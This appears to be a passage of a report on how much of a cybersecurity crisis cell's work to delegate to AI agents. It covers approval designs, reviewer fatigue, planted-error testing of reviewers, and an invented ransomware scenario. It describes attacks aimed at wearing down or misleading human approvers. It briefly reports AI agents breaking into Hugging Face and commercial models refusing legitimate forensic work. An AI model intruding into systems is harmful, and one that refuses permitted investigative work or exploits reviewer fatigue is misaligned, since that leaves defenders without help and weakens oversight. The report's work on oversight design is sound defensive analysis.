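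A company can't assume that its reviewers will trust AI too much, because some people distrust it. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* describes an experiment in which 57 master's students read reports from the Dutch cybersecurity centre, with recommendations labelled as coming from an expert or from an AI. The students tended to disagree more with the recommendations labelled as coming from an AI.

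None of these experiments measured how people approve or refuse containment in a crisis. Participants sorted emails and alerts or adjusted access rules, and no production was at risk. Thurner and colleagues found that interviewees worried more about overreliance than about invented facts, but left a comparison of analysts under time pressure to future research. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, also found no controlled research on how language models affect people's accuracy under stress. Their own study measured the resilience of 21 students but didn't put them in an emergency. Pressure probably makes checking worse because checking takes time, though high stakes might make some reviewers more careful.

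### Approving the actions of thousands of agents

Even a perfect reviewer can check only a limited number of requests. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will soon deploy agents "by the thousands". Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 agents each make ten requests a day and each request takes two minutes to check. The company would need about 42 analysts working eight hours a day on nothing else. In practice it would have fewer, so they would check requests less thoroughly. Thoughtworks' *Securing AI-native systems beyond human-in-the-loop controls* argues that a reviewer with ten outputs a day can read them closely, while one facing 100,000 "approves whatever arrives".

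The usual reply is that companies should ask for fewer approvals and reserve them for the actions that matter most. According to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026), security leaders at the same conference wanted human oversight for high-risk actions, which would still allow agents to do the rest alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, as one example of a product that already works this way. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Microsoft told NIST that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

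*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models why asking for fewer approvals can be safer. A reviewer who tires has limited attention, so each unnecessary request makes her worse at judging the necessary ones. This result comes from a model rather than a study of real reviewers, but invented numbers can illustrate how it could happen. An agent proposes 200 actions, ten of which are wrong. If an analyst reviews all 200 and tires so much that she catches only 20% of the wrong ones, she stops two. If software sends her only the 20 riskiest, including six of the wrong ones, and she catches 80% of those, she stops about five. At these rates, the smaller queue is better as long as it contains at least three of the ten wrong actions.

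The argument therefore depends on software picking out the risky actions. If the software rates risk by the agent's stated confidence, it will miss actions where the agent is confident but wrong. Requiring approval for actions on a fixed list of systems, such as all servers, avoids this problem but is cruder.

Attackers may also exploit a tired reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to show the reviewer a harmless-looking summary. Someone attacking the manufacturer could trigger dozens of minor alerts before touching the server. An hourly cap on approval requests would help only if the surplus requests went to another person or the agent switched to its safe mode.

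### What the reviewer sees, and when

A yes-or-no button is only one way to involve a person. The main alternatives differ in how much they require her to think for herself and when she can intervene.

| Design | What the reviewer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | Answers yes or no to one finished proposal | Agreeing takes the least effort |
| Choice among options | Picks one of several actions | The agent draws up the list |
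| Own decision first | Records her judgement before seeing the agent's | It takes time, and people tend to dislike it |
| Evidence against | Reads reasons why the proposal may be wrong | The agent may have missed the best one |
| Second reviewer | Needs a colleague to approve as well | Both may rely on the same summary |
| Delay before execution | Can cancel the action during a countdown | If she is away, the agent acts alone |
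| Later review with rollback | Checks finished actions and undoes wrong ones | It can't repair lasting damage |

Having analysts decide before they see the AI's answer has some of the best support. Studies in other fields found that this reduces overreliance, because people can't adopt an answer they haven't seen. It would suit a SOC analyst judging whether a login is suspicious, but probably not one responding to 60 encrypted workstations. It can also make people rely on AI too little, particularly experienced analysts who already distrust it.

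Longer explanations may not help people catch an agent's mistakes. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase overreliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A request to isolate a workstation should therefore link to the relevant log entry instead of adding three paragraphs of reasoning.

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested software that gives users no recommendation. The software selected relevant data about an alert and showed evidence for and against each type of attack. Thirteen people without SOC experience classified 86.5% of alerts correctly with the software and 65.4% without it, and took 142 seconds per alert instead of 187. But the software also hid the less relevant data, which may explain much of the gain, and no group received a recommendation for comparison.

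A second reviewer adds little if both people start from the same AI output. Pekaric and colleagues asked students to match four defence strategies to four threats. For two of the strategies, everyone who used a language model gave the same answer, while no more than six of the 11 students without a model chose the same one. If the model is wrong, the second reviewer will probably repeat the mistake, so she should see the raw evidence before the agent's summary.

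Countdowns and later review both suit actions that are easy to reverse. Later review is also the only design in the table that can cover alerts the agent dismissed. Sophos, a security company, closes more than half of its managed cases without human review. One of its executives told PCQuest that companies should look back at agents' decisions especially closely during the first 90 to 180 days.

Experiments comparing these designs in a SOC are rare. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) calls studies of how different trust signals affect analysts' decisions "scant". Until there are more, a reasonable approval request about the 23:52 login would offer two actions, blocking the purchasing department's route to the server or disconnecting the server. It would also prominently display that the nightly backup uses the same account and that nobody has checked the backup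 records.

### An approval at 3 a.m.

Suppose instead that the manufacturer's agent wakes the crisis director at 3 a.m. to report that the attacker has probably reached the production-planning server and to request approval to disconnect it. She can't open the log platform from her phone, and the technician who runs the backup isn't answering. The agent gives its confidence as 90%, and she approves the disconnection.

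Her approval adds a check only if she might have answered differently had the agent been wrong. Here, she would have seen the same message and approved it even if the alarm had been false. The agent in effect decided what happened to the server, although her name is in the log and she may have to answer for the outage. If she refused every such request, she wouldn't be checking the agent either, because she would only be applying a fixed rule against disconnecting servers at night.

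The director can still judge whether stopping an attack is worth losing Saturday's shift. The company could ask her that separately and have someone with access to the backup records determine whether the login was the attacker's.

When nobody can check the facts in time, the company should treat the agent as acting alone, even if a person approves its actions, and limit it accordingly. Otherwise the approval could make things worse, because managers who think a person is checking the agent's work may give it wider permissions.

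### Testing the reviewers

A company can measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes by planting some, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. Bono's method is a good model because the false justifications came from real cases and didn't contradict anything obvious in the email. The manufacturer could take an old request to isolate an infected workstation and replace the machine's name with that of a healthy one. An analyst who read only the summary would approve the request, because the evidence that the machine is healthy would be in the logs.

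The software at the gate must block planted requests even if a reviewer approves them. It should also stop sending them during a declared incident, when a fake request could distract people from a real attack. The test must include correct requests as well, because otherwise a reviewer could pass by refusing everything. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the same point about research, where good reliance means accepting helpful advice as well as rejecting bad advice.

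Small tests give only a rough estimate of r. If reviewers refuse 16 of 20 planted errors, the measured r is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. With 80 out of 100, it narrows to about 71% to 87%. At ten real requests a month, the manufacturer couldn't plant 100 errors without making its analysts unusually suspicious. It could instead have them review a batch of old requests in one sitting, half of them altered. They would know it was a test and probably pay more attention than usual, so the result would be closer to a best case.

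Other analysts should judge the same cases without seeing the agent's proposal. If they make the same mistakes, as analysts in Bono's trial did with the wrong "malicious" verdicts, the evidence is hard to interpret and a different approval screen won't help much. If they make fewer mistakes, the proposal is misleading people.

The company has to test at night to learn about crisis conditions. It could telephone the crisis director unannounced with a mix of sound and unsound requests, while someone on the line makes sure nobody acts on her answers. It should record which facts she asked for, whether she could get them, and how long she took. It should also run the drill on whoever replaces her during holidays.

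Between tests, the activity log can show some warning signs. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. A falling refusal rate is ambiguous, since the agent may have improved or reviewers may have become less careful. Planted errors can help show which. Analysts may reasonably see this monitoring as surveillance. If the company judges them on review time, they can leave a request open for two minutes without reading it.

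Alerts that the agent dismisses need a separate test because they never reach the human approval step. The company can mix alerts from known attacks into a sample of these dismissed alerts and check whether analysts reopen the ones from attacks. Analysts should also investigate some cases without the agent, to stay in practice and to show whether their skills are declining.

When a reviewer misses planted errors, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or retraining. If nearly all reviewers miss the same errors, the company should redesign the approval request and repeat the test before relying on approval to stop that kind of mistake.

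## Which tasks of a crisis cell can be delegated

In this invented scenario, the manufacturer's crisis cell has assembled by telephone at 00:40 on Saturday, an hour after the first alert. The six workstations are isolated, the production-planning server is still connected, and nobody knows yet whether the 23:52 login was the nightly backup or the attacker. Over the next three days the cell has eleven kinds of work to do, from building a timeline to answering a ransom demand, and an agent could do at least part of each.

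### Seven questions

A crisis cell can use the following questions to decide how much of a task to delegate. They draw on Zeltser's matrix, the limits that Yazdinejad and colleagues propose, and the comparison between acting first and asking first. Their order is original to this report, and nobody has tested it in a real crisis.

1. Can someone undo the action in time? If not, a person approves it first.
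2. How far could a mistake reach? Beyond a limit set in advance, a person approves the action first.
3. Does delay cost more than error? If not, the agent asks, because it can afford to wait.
4. Can anyone check the agent's judgement? If not, the agent reports a finding and proposes nothing.
5. Could the attacker have shaped the evidence? If so, the agent reports a finding until an independent source confirms it.
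6. Does the choice trade off values? If so, the agent sets out the options without ranking them.
7. Must a named person answer for this particular choice? If so, the agent may recommend or draft, and that person decides.

When a company decides which crisis cell tasks to delegate, it makes sense to consider first whether someone could undo an error and how far it would reach, because the harm from an error depends on both. If the company started with accountability, it would delegate nothing, since somebody answers for everything it does.

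An agent that may not act alone can often still recommend actions. If nobody can undo an action in time, if its effects could spread too far, or if it can safely wait, the agent proposes it and a person approves or refuses. The agent can also advise a person who must answer for a decision.

But a recommendation needs more support than a finding. To recommend disconnecting the server, the agent has to be right about the attack and assume that stopping it is worth losing a shift of work. If nobody can check the agent's judgement, or the attacker may have planted the evidence, its claim about the attack has too little support. If managers have never ranked the values at stake, it has no basis for assuming that the lost work is worth it. In either case, the agent should report what it found, how it knows, and what each option would lead to, instead of recommending one.

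There are two exceptions. Planted evidence matters less when an action causes little disruption, is limited in scope and is easy to reverse, because the limit restricts what the attacker can gain. An agent may also make recommendations that involve a choice between values if managers have already written down which value takes priority.

### From the second hour to the third day

The levels in the table are those of Zeltser's matrix, from 1 (advice only) to 4 (acting alone, with review afterwards).

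| Task | Highest level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Building the timeline | 4 | It changes nothing, and each entry can link to a log record |
| Keeping the decision log | 3 | Software can record times and messages, but people must confirm what they decided |
| Searching for other infected machines | 4 | Searching changes nothing, though a person should declare machines clean |
| Isolating workstations | 3 | The help desk can reverse it within minutes, and a cap limits mistakes |
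| Disabling the only administrator account | 2, with a tested emergency account | Without one, the company may lock itself out |
| Preserving evidence | 3 | Copying destroys very little, provided the agent can't delete the copies |
| Stopping the production server | 1, findings only | It weighs production against customers' secrets |
| Restoring backups | 2 | An infected backup can bring the attacker back, and an hour's delay costs little |
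| Drafting and sending notifications | 1 | Nobody can unsend a message, and the company answers for its wording |
| Briefing executives | 1 | The briefing influences every decision they make |
| Answering the ransom demand | 1, findings only | It involves money, law and values, and top management must answer for it |

The best evidence from a real incident is for delegating the timeline. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. Most of the attackers' actions had failed, as Fortune (2026) reported, so a person reading the whole log would have spent most of the time on failed attempts. Hugging Face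 gives no error rate for the timeline. It credits AI with detection and analysis but doesn't mention AI when describing how it revoked credentials and rebuilt machines.

AI seems to have helped less while the attack was going on. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a secondary account, reports that the severity of the alerts did not rise as it should have, so nobody saw how they fitted together. During the investigation, the commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to process the attack commands, because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, which it ran on its own machines. A manufacturer should find out before an attack whether its agent will read malicious code, because a refusal may halt work on the timeline during an incident.

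An agent can draft the decision log, but the person who keeps the log should confirm each decision with whoever made it. Sébastien Blard, Renault's cybersecurity director, wants crisis cells to define in advance which information can lead to decisions and to keep a record of those decisions, according to LeMagIT's *Gestion de crise cyber*. An agent can transcribe the call and record the time of each remark, but it may log a passing suggestion to unplug the server as a decision.

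Meanwhile the agent searches the other 794 workstations. Suppose ten of them are infected and the search has a 90% chance of finding each one. If the misses are independent, the search has only about a 35% chance of finding all ten (0.9¹⁰). A person searching by hand would probably do worse, so the agent should search. But someone should order a second search by a different method before the cell tells anyone that the network is clean.

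The agent can isolate any other infected workstation it finds, within the cap. This depends on the company knowing what each machine is. IBM's *How agentic AI enables an autonomous SOC with minimal human involvement* describes a playbook that quarantines any non-server machine running known malicious software, and notes that the playbook can't start until someone has identified the machine. If an outdated inventory lists a server as a workstation, the agent could isolate it and stop a production line.

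At 01:10 the agent reads the backup software's records and finds that no backup ran at 23:52, so the login was the attacker's. The crisis director still has to choose between the assembly lines and the customers' drawings, and the agent can help her mainly with facts. Nathalie Feyt of Schneider Electric said at a French trade fair that the first question in a factory is how much the company loses per hour if a line stops. Alliancy's *Le CISO OT d'EDF plaide pour des exercices de résilience cyber* reports that EDF, the French electricity company, first diagnoses the state of its defences, then makes a prognosis to decide whether to isolate equipment, cut a connection or stop a machine. EDF's security chief for industrial systems was not talking about AI, but an agent could do much of the diagnosis. The prognosis also depends on how the plant works.

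Hend El Ajroud, who manages IT infrastructure at the airline Transavia, claimed at the same fair that companies take 48 to 72 hours on average to decide what to do during a cyberattack, because business departments hesitate over the impact. He didn't name his source. If he is even roughly right, faster findings alone won't help much, but having the hourly cost ready would help more. The manufacturer's director knows that cost and has the server disconnected at 01:20.

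On Saturday the cell reports to the authorities, warns customers and briefs the board. The agent can draft all of this from the timeline, and should mark anything unconfirmed, especially whether the drawings were stolen. A person checks and sends each text. The board briefing also needs a named presenter who has read the evidence behind it. The agent shouldn't need permission for messages within the team, such as waking the on-call manager.

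Restoration begins on Sunday with Thursday night's backup, which may already contain the attacker's tools. Without approval, the agent can restore the backup to a closed test network and search it for those tools, since nothing in production depends on the result. Reconnecting the server to the factory requires approval.

The company must decide whether to pay the ransom before the deadline expires on Monday night. In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Hurley quotes Howard Foard of the consultancy Booz Allen, who treats ransom payment as a decision for executives to practise, weighing financial, legal, operational and reputational risks. An agent can report whether the backups work, whether the attackers' sample files are genuine, and what the insurance policy covers. It should not recommend paying or refusing. It also should not correspond with the criminals, because that would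 expose it to text written by the attackers, and a careless answer could reveal how badly the company needs its files.

### Disabling the only administrator account

The account that logged in to all six workstations is the company's only administrator account. The attacker almost certainly has its password, whatever the backup records show about 23:52. A rule based only on the agent's confidence would let the agent disable the account at once.

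The seven questions immediately rule out disabling the account. Only an administrator can re-enable it, and the company would have no administrator account left. Regaining access to the directory might take a specialist and most of the weekend. The mistake would also affect the nightly backup and several factory systems, which sign in with the same account.

Delay also helps the attacker, who can use the time to create more accounts, or change the password and lock the company out. The evidence is fairly good, since anyone on the call can check the logins in the log platform and compare them with the encrypted machines. An attacker might still use an account conspicuously to provoke the company into disabling it. Disabling the account would also interrupt production, so the decision involves a trade-off of values, and the IT manager is responsible for the directory. As things stand, the agent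 should only report that the account is compromised and list everything that depends on it.

The company can change these answers by preparing an emergency account. Its password stays in a safe, nobody uses it for daily work, and the agent has no control over it. At 00:55 the on-call IT manager signs in with it from a clean laptop and confirms that it can re-enable other accounts. She then blocks the compromised account from logging in to workstations, which leaves the factory systems running. Next she uses the agent's list to move those systems to new accounts one by one. Once they have all moved, she can disable the old account without threatening production, and can re-enable it in a minute.

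At that point the agent can recommend disabling the account and do it after approval. It should then look for sessions the attacker already has open, because disabling an account doesn't always end them. If there is no emergency account, the IT manager has to use the compromised account to create one, and the attacker may notice. An ordinary employee's account is much easier to disable, and the agent could do it at level 3.

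### Wiping a machine that holds evidence

On Sunday the head of purchasing asks for the workstations back by Monday morning. The usual method is to wipe them and reinstall Windows, but the first infected machine may hold the only evidence of how the attacker got in and whether the drawings left the company.

Wiping the buyer's laptop can't be undone without a copy, and if the traces on it are lost, the company might never be able to tell its customers whether their drawings were stolen. Waiting does almost no harm, since the buyer can borrow another laptop. The agent therefore has to ask before wiping it, and whoever approves needs to be able to check that a usable copy exists. The attacker benefits if the evidence disappears, so the agent shouldn't act on any text found on the machine that recommends a quick reinstallation. Legal staff may need the evidence for the police or the insurer,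 so one of them should be responsible for releasing the machine.

According to the *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices* from the French agency ANSSI, the 250 participants in its February 2025 exercise on attacks against AI systems widely recommended cutting a compromised machine's internet access but leaving its power on, because switching it off would clear the evidence in its memory. They also favoured automating some steps, such as isolation and corrective scripts, to speed up the response. These recommendations can conflict, because a script that removes malicious files also removes evidence.

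The agent should therefore copy a machine's contents before wiping them. After isolating the machine and pausing the malicious program, it copies the memory and then the disk. It calculates a fingerprint of each copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the copy, and stores the copies and fingerprints where it has no permission to delete them. A person opens the copies on another computer to check that they are readable. The legal department then releases the machine, and the agent wipes it after approval.

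For six workstations, it is easier for the company to copy the memory, buy new disks and keep the old ones in a cupboard. Nobody has to wipe anything, and the agent can install Windows on the new disks at level 3.

### Sorting security work by mental effort

*Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration for Augmented Cybersecurity Operations* (Yaich, Balondrade et al., 2025) sorts the same work by how hard it is for people. It divides a SOC's work into 29 functions, of which thirteen are about understanding what is happening, eleven about deciding and acting, and five about learning from it afterwards. Crisis management and communication fall under deciding and acting. The paper rates each function by how slowly people have to think, how much attention it takes, and whether it involves one analyst, several SOC staff or the business departments as well.

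Very few functions are quick, undemanding and suitable for one person, the conditions considered best for automation. In *IA et Cybersécurité*, a January talk, Yaich (2026) described 80% of SOC activities as cognitively demanding. Crisis management and communication involve other departments, and the 2025 paper concludes that an automated pipeline can't handle them in isolation. It also calls people irreplaceable for judging business impact and coordinating a crisis response, which agrees with the low levels for briefings and notifications in the table.

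The two ways of sorting tasks give different answers for carrying out technical actions. Yaich and colleagues count this among the strong candidates for automation because it takes little thought. But disconnecting the production-planning server takes one click, and a mistake could lose a shift of production. Building a timeline takes hours of concentration, yet an agent can safely do it alone. Mental effort shows where an agent would save the most work, but not how much harm the agent could do.

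The paper also defines four roles for agents. An assistant advises, an auto-pilot runs predefined actions, a companion reasons alongside the analyst, and an operator decides and acts under limited delegation, for instance when containment is urgent. The researchers add a thirtieth function for the people who supervise these agents. On Friday night at the manufacturer, this job would fall to the only analyst on duty. The researchers had not yet tested the scheme and planned to build prototypes of all four roles.

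Their research belongs to Cybelia, a French programme with industrial partners including Airbus Protect and the electricity grid operator RTE. In an interview for DirectIndustry's *Cybelia* (2026), Yaich said the limits on an agent could depend on the state of the team, and that a team short of staff or handling several incidents might fully delegate certain low-impact decisions. The restriction to low-impact decisions matters because a shortage of staff makes delay more harmful without reducing the harm from a wrong action. An attacker can also cause the shortage by striking on a Friday night. Yaich counted shutting down and restarting industrial systems among the hardest actions to delegate, because they can affect human life.

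### What exercises have tested

Large exercises would be a good way to test how well AI serves a crisis cell, but the published ones offer little evidence. In NATO's Cyber Coalition 2026, about 1,800 participants spent a week defending digital versions of their own countries. One of its lead planners told The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) that the exercise does not use AI at present. Security and ethical concerns had made the planners hesitate.

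In February 2026, the UK's Defence Cyber Marvel exercise gave about 40 teams AI-supported security software. According to Garside's *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026*, an account by the software's vendor, the organisers switched off automatic blocking for most of the exercise because it would have stopped too many attacks and spoiled the game. Teams could use the software fully only towards the end, after the attackers had established themselves. This was sensible for training, but it means that for most of the exercise nobody could see how often automatic blocking would have blocked harmless activity.

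The port exercises by Mohsin and colleagues came closer, but they tested technical defence, not the work of directors, lawyers and press officers. A company can fill part of this gap with its own discussion exercise. An agent could write the executives' briefing, and the organisers could plant one serious error in it to see whether anyone asks for the evidence.

### Where the three views disagree

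The three views agree on most of the table, but not on containment.

People who want to reserve consequential decisions for humans could let an agent isolate a purchasing workstation, since production doesn't depend on it. Many of them would still have the analyst approve each request. Supporters of task-by-task authority would wait until the agent had a good record. Advocates of autonomy wouldn't wait, and would probably want a cap high enough to include the sixth machine.

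Opinions differ on whether the agent should disable the old administrator account once the emergency account works. The most cautious would still leave the decision to the crisis cell, because factory systems might depend on the old account in ways nobody has noticed. Supporters of task-by-task authority would have the agent ask for approval first. Advocates of autonomy would want the emergency account and the separate factory accounts set up months earlier, so that the agent could disable the old account at 23:50.

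They disagree most about the server. Once the backup records had ruled out a backup at 01:10, the agent's estimate would have been well above the 76% threshold for acting without approval, and an autonomous agent could have disconnected the server ten minutes before the director did. If the invented 100,000 euros of damage builds up evenly over 40 minutes, those ten minutes cost about 25,000 euros. An advocate of autonomy can fairly say that this was an expensive delay, since the decision was the same. But the threshold depends on euro values for a lost shift and for the customers' drawings, so the agent could have used it only if managers had agreed on those values before the attack.
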